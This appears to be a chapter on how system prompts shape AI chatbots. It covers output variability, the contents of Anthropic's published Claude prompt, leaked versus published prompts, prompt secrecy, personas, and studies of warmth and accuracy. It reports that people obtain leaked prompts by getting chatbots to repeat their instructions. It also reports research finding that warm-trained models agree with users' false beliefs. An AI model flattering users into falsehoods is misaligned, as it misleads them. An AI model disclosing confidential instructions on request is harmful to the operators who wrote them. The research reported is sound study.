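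Some of this is harmless rewording, but answers also differ when wording cannot matter. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) tested how well four models could identify the faulty lines in computer programs. It ran each case 13 times at a temperature of 0 and compared only which lines the models chose. Depending on the model and the collection of programs, between 42% and 87% of cases had at least two different answers.

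Averages can hide such changes. *MemCode* (2026) ran GPT-4o mini six times at a temperature of 0 on 1,540 questions that test long-term memory. The best and worst runs differed by only 13 correct answers, or 0.84 percentage points. The overall score was stable, but many more individual answers could have changed, since a newly correct answer cancels out a newly wrong one. Those changes matter to a customer, who gets only one answer, even if a developer comparing two system prompts may care mainly about the average.

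Models also differ in how consistent they are under the same prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave three models descriptions of survey respondents and had them answer two questions as those people would, ten times each at a temperature of 0.2. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. The main analysis used each model's most common answer across the ten runs. This is a simple way to reduce variation, but it multiplies the number of model calls and can make a common mistake look more certain.

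The engineering study found a similar gap between two newer models. On one set with 25 solvable problems, GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs. GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 in all three runs, so its success on the other 8 varied between runs.

The most detailed test of a fixed prompt used an open-ended business task. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, asked models to find the main themes in customer feedback, such as the top five reasons why customers wrote in. They requested ten runs for each question, with the same records, prompt and output schema. For each pair of runs, they calculated the theme churn:

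churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two runs, and M is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with three in common have a churn of 0.4. A separate model measured how similar the theme names were, so a reworded name could still count as a match.

With 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average churn of 0.765. For two lists of five themes, that would mean little more than one theme in common. The schema guaranteed a list of themes with a count for each, but it didn't control which themes the model found. Bagal and colleagues also tried three system prompts, including one that asked for standard labels, stable boundaries between themes and fixed rules for breaking ties. The 0.765 comes from the prompt with the lowest overall churn. Splitting the records among ten model calls and combining the results raised the churn to 0.841.

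Churn fell to 0.104 when the same model used a stored set of themes, with each record assigned to its themes before anyone asked the question. Themes that appeared in both runs had identical counts. In the other designs, the model had to invent the categories again each time, and even a prompt written for consistency left many reasonable ways to do it. The study measured only stability, and a poor set of stored themes could still produce the same misleading report every month.

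## What commercial system prompts contain and who can read them

Many developers can no longer set the temperature of the models they rent, so the prompt has become their main way of steering them. A general-purpose chatbot's system prompt can be thousands of words long. The one Anthropic uses for Claude Opus 5 in its own apps has roughly 4,000 words. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English documentation page with an Indonesian title, gives the version dated 9 November 2026.

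### One prompt from beginning to end

Anthropic writes almost all of this prompt in the third person, using sentences like "Claude uses a warm tone" rather than commands like the bicycle shop's "Be friendly". The text reads like a description of someone called Claude. This fits the idea that a prompt selects a character, but the grammar alone doesn't show that the model uses the prompt that way.

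Product facts come first and take up about a fifth of the text. They include the name of the selected model, a list of Anthropic's other models and products, and the addresses of its support pages. A model can't learn most of this in training, because its training data end before the company releases it. For example, the prompt includes a notice that Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Opus 5's knowledge is reliable only up to the end of May, so without the notice its replies might deny the suspension. Anthropic therefore instructs it to confirm the suspension if anyone asks.

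Users can also switch to Opus 5 in the middle of a conversation. It then receives the previous model's replies as part of the text, and Anthropic warns it that earlier messages naming a different model may be accurate. Other users get Opus 5 without choosing it, because Anthropic's safeguards redirect some requests from the Fable models. In case these users ask about it, the prompt includes a passage from the company's blog that Claude can quote. The prompt also describes the situation as "very recent", although Fable 5 came out five months earlier.

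By default, Claude should help unless doing so would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm". A request that is merely edgy, hypothetical or uncomfortable does not meet that standard.

The rules on refusals come next. The strictest concern child safety, where Anthropic puts some words in capitals. Once Claude has refused a request on these grounds, it should treat the rest of the conversation with extreme caution. When asked about weapons, it should disregard the user's stated purpose and judge the conversation as a whole, so that nobody can assemble a design through a series of small requests. It should not write or even explain malicious code, whatever the reason. This rule is hard to reconcile with the default stance, because explaining a decades-old computer virus to a student creates little concrete risk. A person would probably let the specific rule override the general one,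 but the prompt doesn't specify which takes priority.

For legal and financial questions, Claude should supply facts and leave the decision to the user. The medical section covers only questions about a child's dose of an over-the-counter medicine. Claude should ask for the child's age and weight if it has neither, and search the web for the product's label. If it can't find the label, it should not give a dose from memory. A particular failure probably prompted such a narrow rule.

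One of the longest parts, on user wellbeing, follows a passage on tone and formatting. When a user is in crisis, Claude should put their wellbeing ahead of the task. It should not diagnose anyone, and if someone seems to be losing touch with reality, it should share its concern and avoid reinforcing the false beliefs. If a user shows signs of disordered eating, it should give no specific numbers for diet or exercise for the rest of the conversation, even to support healthier goals. Anthropic also specifies which eating disorder helpline to recommend, because another well-known one has closed.

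After a short passage on reminders that Anthropic may add during a conversation, the prompt covers political and moral questions. If a user wants a persuasive essay, Claude should give "the best case its defenders would make", present it as theirs and end with opposing views, even when Claude agrees with the essay. If a user asks who a politician is, Claude should describe the person's background, positions and record without volunteering arguments for or against them. If a user asks for a critique, Claude should give a full one, then the strongest arguments on the other side in a few sentences. If a user wants help deciding how to vote, Claude can name a candidate who matches their stated views, but can't name a party or provide a completed ballot.

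Under the short remaining instructions, Claude should admit mistakes without excessive apology and point users to web search for events after its knowledge ends. The last line is a request for reasonably concise output. The current date appears only near the end, where the software fills in a placeholder. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) noticed the same arrangement in the prompt for Fable 5.1 and thought it made sense for caching. A service can reuse its computations for the start of a prompt as long as that text stays the same.

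### What hundreds of prompts contain

The Opus 5 prompt is mostly about conduct, but Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026) report in *Configuration, Not Conscience* that most of the text in commercial prompts deals with tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as a web search or a program that edits files, and the prompt has to explain when and how to use it. They used four public collections to gather 407 prompts for products from 62 companies. Only 31 came from the companies themselves, all from Anthropic, and the rest are leaked copies or reconstructions. Some documents appear more than once, so about 370 are distinct.

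A simple program split each prompt into roughly paragraph-length blocks and assigned each block to the category whose typical words it matched best. Tools and procedures accounted for 58% of the words, formatting and style for 12%, memory and context for 7%, safety for 5%, and identity and persona for 3%.

In a pilot check of 48 blocks, six from each category, the program labeled 35 correctly, or 73%. For tools and for safety, it labeled four of the six correctly. The labels it was checked against also came from keyword matching, not from independent human readers. Errors on this scale make the percentages less precise, but they probably don't change which category is largest. If a third of the words under tools belonged elsewhere, tools would still account for about 39% of the text. The strictest wording shows a similar pattern. Of 4,725 lines with words such as "CRITICAL" or "NEVER", 639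 dealt with tools and 56 with harmful content.

The totals also depend on which prompts people collect. The collections include 108 prompts for coding agents, which write and run programs, and in that group tools take up more than 80% of the words. By contrast, one researcher who read the prompts judged that 152 of the 155 for chat assistants emphasised caution or truth-seeking. Word count is also a poor measure of importance because, as Patsakis and colleagues point out, a single sentence can be decisive.

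Neumann and colleagues found a much larger share of text about identity in 1,309 prompts, whose content they sorted into seven topics: role and identity, capabilities, communication style, safety, technical operation, values, and response quality. Most of the prompts were for single-purpose chatbots that people had built on platforms such as ChatGPT, for example a German teacher for beginners. In these prompts, more than 40% of the text segments concerned the chatbot's role and identity. The share was over 25% even in prompts for general products, compared with the 3% that Patsakis and colleagues found for identity and persona.

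Part of the gap comes from the method. Neumann and colleagues used a language model to score segments of about a sentence on each topic separately, so one segment could count towards several topics. In the other study, a paragraph that names the chatbot and then explains three tools would probably count entirely as tools. Both results suggest that more of a small chatbot's prompt describes who the chatbot is, while more of a large product's prompt describes what it can operate.

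### What published and leaked copies leave out

The published Opus 5 prompt contains little about tools because Anthropic publishes only the core of what its models receive. Patsakis and colleagues had both the published prompt and a leaked copy for each of five earlier Claude models. The last column of the table shows how many of the five-word sequences in the published prompt also appear in the leaked copy.

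| Claude model | Published prompt, words | Leaked copy, words | Published text found in leaked copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2,819 | 14,190 | 86% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 2,882 | 23,425 | 38% |
| Opus 4.7 | 3,678 | 21,177 | 76% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,344 | 24,784 | 94% |
| Fable 5 | 2,677 | 17,501 | 88% |

On average, the leaked prompts are 6.6 times as long as the published ones. Safety takes up 35% of the published text and 9% of the leaked text, while tools take up 17% and 57%. The leaked prompts still contain more text on safety. Multiplying the averages gives about 1,800 words on safety in a leaked prompt and about 1,100 in a published one. Safety's share is smaller because the leaked prompts have about 11,000 more words about tools.

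Willison found the same gap by asking Claude. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), he asked the chatbot to list its tools and got 23, including ones for weather, sports data and recipes, whose descriptions are missing from the published prompt. In September he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending abusive conversations, which Anthropic no longer mentioned in the published text. The chatbot described detailed rules for the tool and said they came from blocks that the software adds after the core prompt, depending on which features are switched on. A model can be wrong about its own instructions, but this explanation fits the extra length of the leaked copies.

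Leaked copies contain more text, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it is genuine. People usually obtain them by getting a chatbot to repeat its instructions. The model samples this reply like any other, so it may drop, reword or invent passages. In *OpenAI* (2025), a post about ChatGPT's study mode, Willison tried several approaches, got the same text each time and concluded that it was probably the real prompt. This is a reasonable test because a model that copies text from its input gives each next token a probability close to 1, whereas text it makes up tends to differ from run to run. But getting the same text each time doesn't show that the copy is complete.

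For four of the five Claude models, the overlap with the published prompt shows that the leaked copy is mostly genuine where it can be checked. The other 17,000 or so words can't be checked this way. The low overlap for Sonnet 4.6 might mean that the two versions date from different times, or that the leaked copy is poor.

Leaked prompts also appear to change much more between versions than published ones. Patsakis and colleagues counted the words added and removed in each update, so a replaced word counts twice. The average was 1,319 words across 11 updates to the published Sonnet prompts and 1,424 across 8 updates to the published Opus prompts. These are large changes for prompts of about 3,000 words. In a series of leaked Claude prompts, the average was 15,049. Patsakis and colleagues take this as a sign that the leaked record is unstable. If one copy includes the tool instructions and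 the next does not, the difference looks like a very large revision.

Even a perfect copy of a system prompt would show only what the model receives. Patsakis and colleagues compared texts but did not test whether the differences change how the products behave.

### How companies write and revise their prompts

Microsoft's published advice to designers, *System prompt engineering*, divides a prompt into a role, a task, rules and an example of an ideal response. It recommends refining the prompt with product managers, engineers and scientists. Content designers write the prompts for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in a mix of Python code and English, according to Microsoft's *Content designers the unsung heroes of design*.

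Much of the advice is about making rules easy to check. Microsoft's *Define system-level behavior* recommends stating both what a product does and what it does not do. Its example is an assistant that summarises meetings but does not make decisions or approve next steps. Another sample rule forbids the assistant to say "I checked" unless a tool has returned the result. Microsoft's *Define task behavior patterns* recommends verbs for actions a reviewer can observe, such as "ask", "decline" and "cite". In the bicycle shop's prompt, a reviewer could check "use three sentences at most" but not "Be friendly".

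Microsoft's *Advanced prompt engineering* warns that a prompt can fit its own examples too closely or fail in unusual cases, and recommends testing it on both realistic and hostile requests. When replies vary between runs, Microsoft's *Safety system message templates* suggests looking for conflicting instructions or unclear priorities. If one line asks for brief answers and another for thorough ones, for example, a short reply and a long one may both remain likely, so the random draw can produce either. Patsakis and colleagues found language asking for brevity and language asking for thoroughness together in 286 of their 407 prompts. Many of these pairs may be harmless, since a developer can want short chat replies and detailed reports.

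Willison compared the prompts in Anthropic's archive for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and Opus 4.7, from April. He found that Anthropic had greatly expanded the child safety rules and added the one on disordered eating. A new rule let Claude decline to give a one-word answer to a contested question. Willison connected this to a popular trick of forcing a chatbot to say yes or no and sharing the screenshot. Anthropic also added an instruction to attempt a task when only minor details were missing, without interviewing the user first.

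Anthropic also removed the older prompt's statement that Donald Trump was the current US president. Willison explains that without this line the model would deny it, because of its knowledge cutoff and because its training data included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 had more recent training data, so the line was no longer necessary. Anthropic also dropped a ban on the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", presumably, Willison thought, because the new model no longer overused them.

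That ban returned in September with Fable 5.1 and is still in the November prompt for Opus 5. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026), Breunig calls the ban a "hot fix", a quick repair to a finished product. He suggests that either the habit was hard to remove by training or someone reported it too late.

Breunig worked from a leaked copy, so he could also compare instructions that Anthropic does not publish. The Fable 5 prompt specified how many tool calls to make for each kind of question, from one for a single fact to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced the numbers with a request to use as many as needed and no more. Breunig guesses that newer models follow instructions so literally that precise numbers did harm. He mentions a user whose old instructions for making slides gave terrible results with Fable until the user deleted many of them.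 The evidence is thin, but it suggests that developers should retest old prompts when they change models.

Some revisions seem to respond to events outside the company. The Fable 5.1 prompt gained a long passage against reproducing song lyrics. Willison noticed it within days of news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic over lyrics in its training data, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. The passage also covers drawings of well-known characters. In its example, Claude declines to put Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison tried the request, Claude gave nearly the same reply and also offered a skateboarding axolotl. A single example in a prompt can therefore make a particular reply very likely. The November prompt for Opus 5 has no section on lyrics, so two models in the same app can work under different rules.

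The reasons for other changes are unclear. Fable 5's prompt included instructions not to encourage people to keep talking to it, and Fable 5.1's does not. Breunig wondered whether the old rule made conversations end too abruptly or reduced use of the product. Some revisions are almost trivial. From the product facts to the section on wellbeing, the Opus 5 prompt of 9 November differs from that of 30 October only in the names of newer models and one item missing from a list of Fable's safeguards.

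Small firms seldom put this much work into a prompt. Many install a chatbot plugin, a ready-made add-on that connects their website to a commercial model. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) randomly picked 300 websites that used the most popular plugin and recovered the prompts of 219. They compared these with the templates the plugin's developer supplied, measuring how much of the shorter text also appeared in the longer one. By this measure, 76% of the prompts contained over 80% of a known template, and 31% were exact copies. The first figure may be slightly too high, because a very short prompt made from a few template sentences would also score highly.

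One popular template has the chatbot act as a support agent. Another has it act as a document that the customer is talking to. Owners who changed the text mostly gave the chatbot a name, added facts about the business, asked it to collect contact details or adjusted its tone. About 5% of the prompts instructed the chatbot to collect personal information, which then goes to the company that runs the model as well as to the website. Owners may not have considered this. Around 96% instructed the chatbot to refuse questions unrelated to its task or not covered by its documents. A customer who meets the same cautious manner on several websites may therefore be dealing with the same template. These figures cover only one plugin, and businesses that pay for larger customer-service systems may take more care.

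### Why most companies keep prompts secret

Neumann and colleagues list several legitimate reasons for companies to keep system prompts secret. Publishing a prompt may help attackers override its instructions or help users find ways around safety rules. It may also reveal methods that a company considers proprietary.

The worry about copying has some basis. Patsakis and colleagues found that half of the five-word sequences in one prompt for CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, also appear in the prompt of another assistant, Cline. The sentence introducing the assistant is identical in both except for the product's name. The researchers conclude that the two prompts share source text, though comparing the texts can't show how it got from one to the other.

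Secrecy works less well as a security measure. Many companies instruct their chatbots not to reveal the prompt, and some advise other developers to do the same. Patsakis and colleagues observe that most of the prompts in their collection were leaked, so such instructions don't effectively prevent disclosure. Developers should assume that somebody will eventually read any password or private data they put in a system prompt.

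Anthropic has published the system prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024, which ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* called a rare move for the industry. It does not publish the prompts for Claude Code, its coding agent, or Cowork, its agent for office work. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* compared in November 2025, only Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI published prompts for their leading products. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba did not.

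xAI began publishing after unauthorised changes to the prompt of its chatbot, Grok, had caused two scandals. It uses a public repository that anyone may copy from. The repository even includes text that xAI adds at the start when other businesses use Grok through its API. But in July 2025, when xAI blamed a passage in the prompt for antisemitic replies, Willison could not find that passage in the published history. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and he recommended automating it. A published prompt is useful as a record only if it matches the one in use.

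In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. His claim conflicts with the Future of Life Institute's list. xAI may have stopped updating its repository, or Willison may not have counted it as a major lab.

OpenAI is harder to classify. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, promised further transparency when the company changes their behaviour significantly, for example through system messages, which is weaker than a promise to publish the prompts. But OpenAI has been fairly relaxed about people reading them. It announced that it had written the instructions for study mode with teachers and scientists, and Willison found that the company mostly did not seem to stop its chatbots from revealing such instructions. In April 2026, Willison (2026) also quoted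 from the base instructions for GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Legal rules have so far given officials more access to system prompts than they have given the public. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for makers of the most capable models agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that includes its system prompt.

The memorandum *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires US federal agencies buying language models to ask vendors for four things, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. The system prompt is not one of the four, but an agency may ask for it if it needs more information to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral, and it may ask resellers about prompts they have added. The memorandum does not require vendors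 to publish their prompts, though its neutrality principle makes an exception for political judgements that are "readily accessible to the end user", which might give some companies a reason to do so. It expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues asked 109 people about system prompts and presented the results at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. Only 12% had been completely unaware of system prompts. After seeing examples from Anthropic and xAI, nearly all participants saw benefits, above all safety and accuracy, and 84% also saw risks. They worried most that a prompt could give a chatbot biased views. One participant suspected that companies might use prompts to get answers that served their own interests.

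About 89% wanted at least some transparency, but only 27% wanted the full prompt, and 23% preferred a summary. Summaries are easier to read than 4,000 words of rules, but readers would have to trust the company not to leave out anything awkward. The most popular times for disclosure were a person's first use of a chatbot (60%) and whenever the company updates the system (55%).

Most participants (73%) accepted that publishing prompts carries security risks, and 57% accepted that it could lead to misuse. Their support for transparency despite these risks is a stronger result than the 89% alone. But the group was small and consisted mostly of regular users, 44% of whom used AI at least daily. They had also just read about system prompts in the survey, so people who seldom think about the subject might care less.

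In the same survey, 79% of respondents wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. More chose to set their own preferences (20%) or pick from ready-made options (15%). Claude's apps already offer something similar through user preferences and selectable writing styles.

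## How prompts set tone, persona and output standards

A personality preset such as "Friendly" appears in an app's menu as a single word, but it stands for a set of written instructions. A developer who wants the same effect through an API has to write similar instructions. The prompts that companies publish use a few techniques to do this, each suited to a different kind of behaviour.

### Devices for writing a persona

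The shortest way to set a persona is to name an identity. One of the four sample prompts in OpenAI's guide *Shaping your agent's personality* begins by telling the model it is "a focused, formal, and exacting AI Agent". A sentence like this affects vocabulary, sentence length and manners. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) reports that over 90% of the 1,309 prompts collected by Neumann and colleagues include instructions about role or identity. But a short identity can be interpreted in several ways. An "exacting" assistant might be careful with figures, or it might correct the customer's grammar, so OpenAI's prompt also forbids comments on spelling and grammar.

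In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic sets most of the tone by describing Claude in the third person as a warm and kind character that does not assume the worst about people's judgement or abilities. Anthropic adds that Claude is still willing to push back and be honest, presumably because a character who is only warm might agree with everything. It also describes Claude as writing "plainly, the way a knowledgeable person would talk". This gives the model a familiar kind of speaker to imitate, which covers more situations than a list of rules could.

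Prompts use bans to stop habits that persist even after the desired style has been described. Besides the ban on "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", the Opus 5 prompt rules out stock phrases such as "worth noting" and some sentence patterns, including asides between dashes and sentences that hold back their point until after a colon. Anthropic also tells the model to use short, direct sentences instead. OpenAI's sample prompt for an efficient assistant bans emojis, greetings and closing remarks, which the model can leave out without replacing them.

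Other rules set length and format. Claude should keep its replies brief and give high-level summaries when asked for explanations, unless the user wants more depth. It should use lists only if the user asks for one or the content has enough parts for a list to help. Because a chatbot can otherwise respond to a simple request with several questions, Claude should avoid asking more than one per reply and try to answer an ambiguous request before asking what the user meant.

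OpenAI's guide includes GPT-5.2's reply, as the efficient assistant, to a request for a tomato soup shopping list. The reply has no greeting or closing remark, as instructed. But it lists 18 items, 10 of them marked optional, although the prompt asks for concise replies. Leaving out a greeting takes little judgement, but the model has to interpret how short a "concise" shopping list should be.

An example gives the model wording to copy. OpenAI's prompt for a fact-based assistant tells the model to qualify its statements and supplies the phrase "based on the provided context". The model may then use the phrase even where it doesn't fit, much as Claude reused the skateboarding axolotl. Anthropic's tone passages contain no sample replies, perhaps to avoid this problem.

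Anthropic often gives reasons for its rules. Claude should avoid three words, including "honestly", because they "come off as disingenuous", and it should generally not repeat users' words back to them because this can seem rude. A reason may help the model handle cases the rule doesn't mention. For example, a model that connects "honestly" with sounding insincere might also avoid "frankly", which is not on the list.

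A persona also needs limits, because a sarcastic chatbot might otherwise write a sarcastic job application. Three of OpenAI's four sample prompts tell the model not to impose the persona on emails, code comments or other texts that the user asks for.

### One question under two prompts

Suppose a customer writes to the bicycle shop: "My new chain slips when I pedal hard. It can't be wear, can it?" The table shows two prompts the shop might try and a suitable reply under each, all invented.

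| | Warm prompt | Brief prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | You are a friendly mechanic at Fernhill Cycles. Show that you understand the customer's frustration, and use everyday words. | You staff the workshop desk at Fernhill Cycles. Answer first, then give the reason. Use two sentences at most and no greeting. |
| Reply | How annoying, when you've only just fitted it! I'm afraid it could still be wear, because old sprockets often don't grip a new chain. Please go easy on the pedals until we've had a look, as a sudden slip can throw you off balance. | It could be, because new chains often slip on worn sprockets. Avoid pedalling hard until a mechanic has checked it, as a slip can throw you off balance. |

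The opening, length and amount of sympathy change, but the likely cause, degree of confidence and safety warning should stay the same. The customer clearly hopes to hear that nothing else needs replacing, so the warm prompt has failed if it produces "You're right, a new chain rules that out."

The system prompt can affect every word of a reply, so an instruction to be "friendly" may change whether the model writes "it could" or "it can't", as well as how it greets the user. Only experiments can show how often a persona changes a reply's factual claims along with its tone.

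### Presets and tone settings in ChatGPT

ChatGPT users can choose between a default style and six presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025 they have also been able to adjust particular traits, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can set each to More, Default or Less. Setting warmth to Less should make ChatGPT more neutral but "keep the same response length and completeness".

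OpenAI states that a preset doesn't change what ChatGPT can do or which safety rules it follows. The preset also shouldn't affect the things a user asks ChatGPT to make. Someone who has chosen Friendly and asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get ordinary code without any chat in it. Saved memories and instructions given during the conversation can override the preset.

OpenAI illustrates the presets with answers to the same questions in all seven styles. On simple factual questions, the main answer stays the same. All seven confirm that ants farm fungi, for example. But the styles add different details, and only the Quirky answer claims that ants were already farming in the time of the dinosaurs. A playful style can therefore add claims that need checking.

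The answers differ more when the question calls for judgement. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, ChatGPT answers "possible but limited" in the Efficient style and "not really" in the Candid one. Another user asks if they are overthinking because somebody read their message an hour ago and hasn't replied. The Professional answer is that they probably are, while the Efficient one is that an hour of silence doesn't support any conclusion. These are single replies, so some of the differences may come from random sampling. The Professional replies also don't always fit OpenAI's description of the style as polished and precise, since the one about the raccoon includes the phrase "a furry little Serena Williams".

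### What expert roles change

Many system prompts begin with "You are a helpful assistant" or "You are an expert in law". Developers may hope such a role will make answers more accurate as well as more professional. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested the effect on accuracy in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They gave open models from four families 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used exam covering subjects from law to physics. They tried 162 roles, including 112 occupations. Some prompts told the model that it had the role, and others that it was talking to someone who did.

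No role made the model significantly more accurate than a prompt without one. Most roles made no significant difference, and some made the answers worse. Telling the model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than roles that didn't.

Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question after seeing the results. But their methods for predicting the best role in advance often did no better than random choice. We would expect this if roles mostly cause random changes in the answers to questions where the model is uncertain. With 162 roles tried on each question, at least one will often produce the right answer by luck.

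Assigning a role can change a model's answers considerably without making them better on average. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and compared the results with those from 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant". For every model and set of questions, the personas produced more variation than the rewordings.

In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and their results are more favourable to expert roles. Depending on the model and the type of expert, a role that matched the task either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with accuracy rising significantly on 37% of the tasks and falling significantly on none when its role was an expert in a fairly specific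 field, such as ancient history. Gemma 2 27B lost accuracy on 22% of the tasks and gained accuracy on half as many when its role was an expert in a very narrow field.

A developer who wants the role for its tone can fairly count "no significant difference" as a success, but one who wants better answers can count only the tasks with a clear gain, which were usually a minority.

The same study found that irrelevant details can lower accuracy more than the wrong expertise does. The researchers told the models "Your name is Alexander" or "Your favorite color is green", for example, before asking the same questions. In the worst case, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points. Because they reported the worst result from a group of names or colours, we would expect a small drop by chance, but not one that large. Their attempted fixes worked only for the largest and most capable models. A business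 that gives its chatbot a name should therefore test it with the name in place.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer drawback. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a small model was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. It correctly answered 35/36 without a persona, but when given a mathematics expert persona it counted only nine suitable outcomes.

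The personas did help with some other tasks. Hu and colleagues had a language model grade open-ended answers out of ten. The long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. In one test, a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the share of attacks the models refused from 53.2% to 70.9%.

Hu and colleagues think that personas strengthen what a model learned in post-training, such as format and refusals, and interfere with knowledge from the first stage of training. The fall in MMLU accuracy fits this explanation, but some results fit it less well. Reasoning scores rose by 0.40, for instance, while mathematics scores fell by 0.10. They also acknowledge that the science persona added no knowledge and mainly steered the model towards a structured format that the grading model scored more highly.

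An overall score can hide such trade-offs. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 1,140 open-ended questions, with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities and was not told which prompt had produced each answer. For the matched role in the table, software chose one of 38 detailed roles to fit each question.

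| Quality | No role | General expert | Matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The average scores are almost identical, but answers written with a matched role contained more specialist terms, warnings and structured advice, and were harder to read. They were also much longer, and the grading model may have counted some of that length as depth. Matched roles did best in medicine and psychology and on requests for advice, where a warning can be useful. On requests for an explanation alone, the model scored higher with no role (4.44) than with one (4.32).

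A role can also affect a model in ways that its replies hardly show. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues gave two small models occupational roles, such as a company lawyer and a law professor, and asked each the same questions. On questions outside the role's field, the replies rarely expressed the role fully, but the models' internal activity still reflected it. A developer who sees no sign of the persona in a few replies therefore cannot conclude that it has no effect.

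Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not carry over to newer ones. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a persona's measured effects in one small open model often poorly predicted its effects in another, or even in the same model when the wording changed.

### Does warmth make a chatbot less accurate?

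People often soften bad news to spare someone's feelings, and a model that learns warmth from human writing might learn this habit too. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher argued in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) that it does. Nature published the final version in 2026 under a more cautious title, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with users when they are wrong.

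In the main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues made five models warmer through training. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style, and trained the models on the result. They told GPT-4o to preserve the replies' exact meaning and factual accuracy. In tests on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models made 7.43 percentage points more errors on average than the originals. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.

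To check whether any extra training would have reduced accuracy in the same way, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These versions were about as accurate as the originals, and some were more accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and arithmetic, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

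Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute this explanation. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind, once with the original replies and once with warm ones. On questions about common misconceptions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 74% to 65% with either set of replies. On arithmetic problems, it fell from 39% to 25% with the original replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy came mainly from training on long conversations that had little in common with the test questions.

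They are right that the earlier study lacked a comparison with untouched replies, but their explanation doesn't account for why the cold models stayed accurate after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, so general damage from training could have hidden a smaller effect of warmth.

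Another of their own experiments suggests that training models to be warm can worsen some results. They trained the models on examples closer to the tests, with replies that were either warm throughout or suited to the subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Warm training hardly affected Llama's results on arithmetic or misconceptions. But on a test of whether pressure makes a model contradict the answers it gives otherwise, Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with uniform warmth, and only to 42% with a varied tone. The other two models also did worse with uniform warmth than with a varied tone. The experiment had no neutral version, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to warmth alone.

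When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions into the system prompts of three of the original models, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it had after warmth training. However, the drop reached 14 points for one model when users stated false beliefs.

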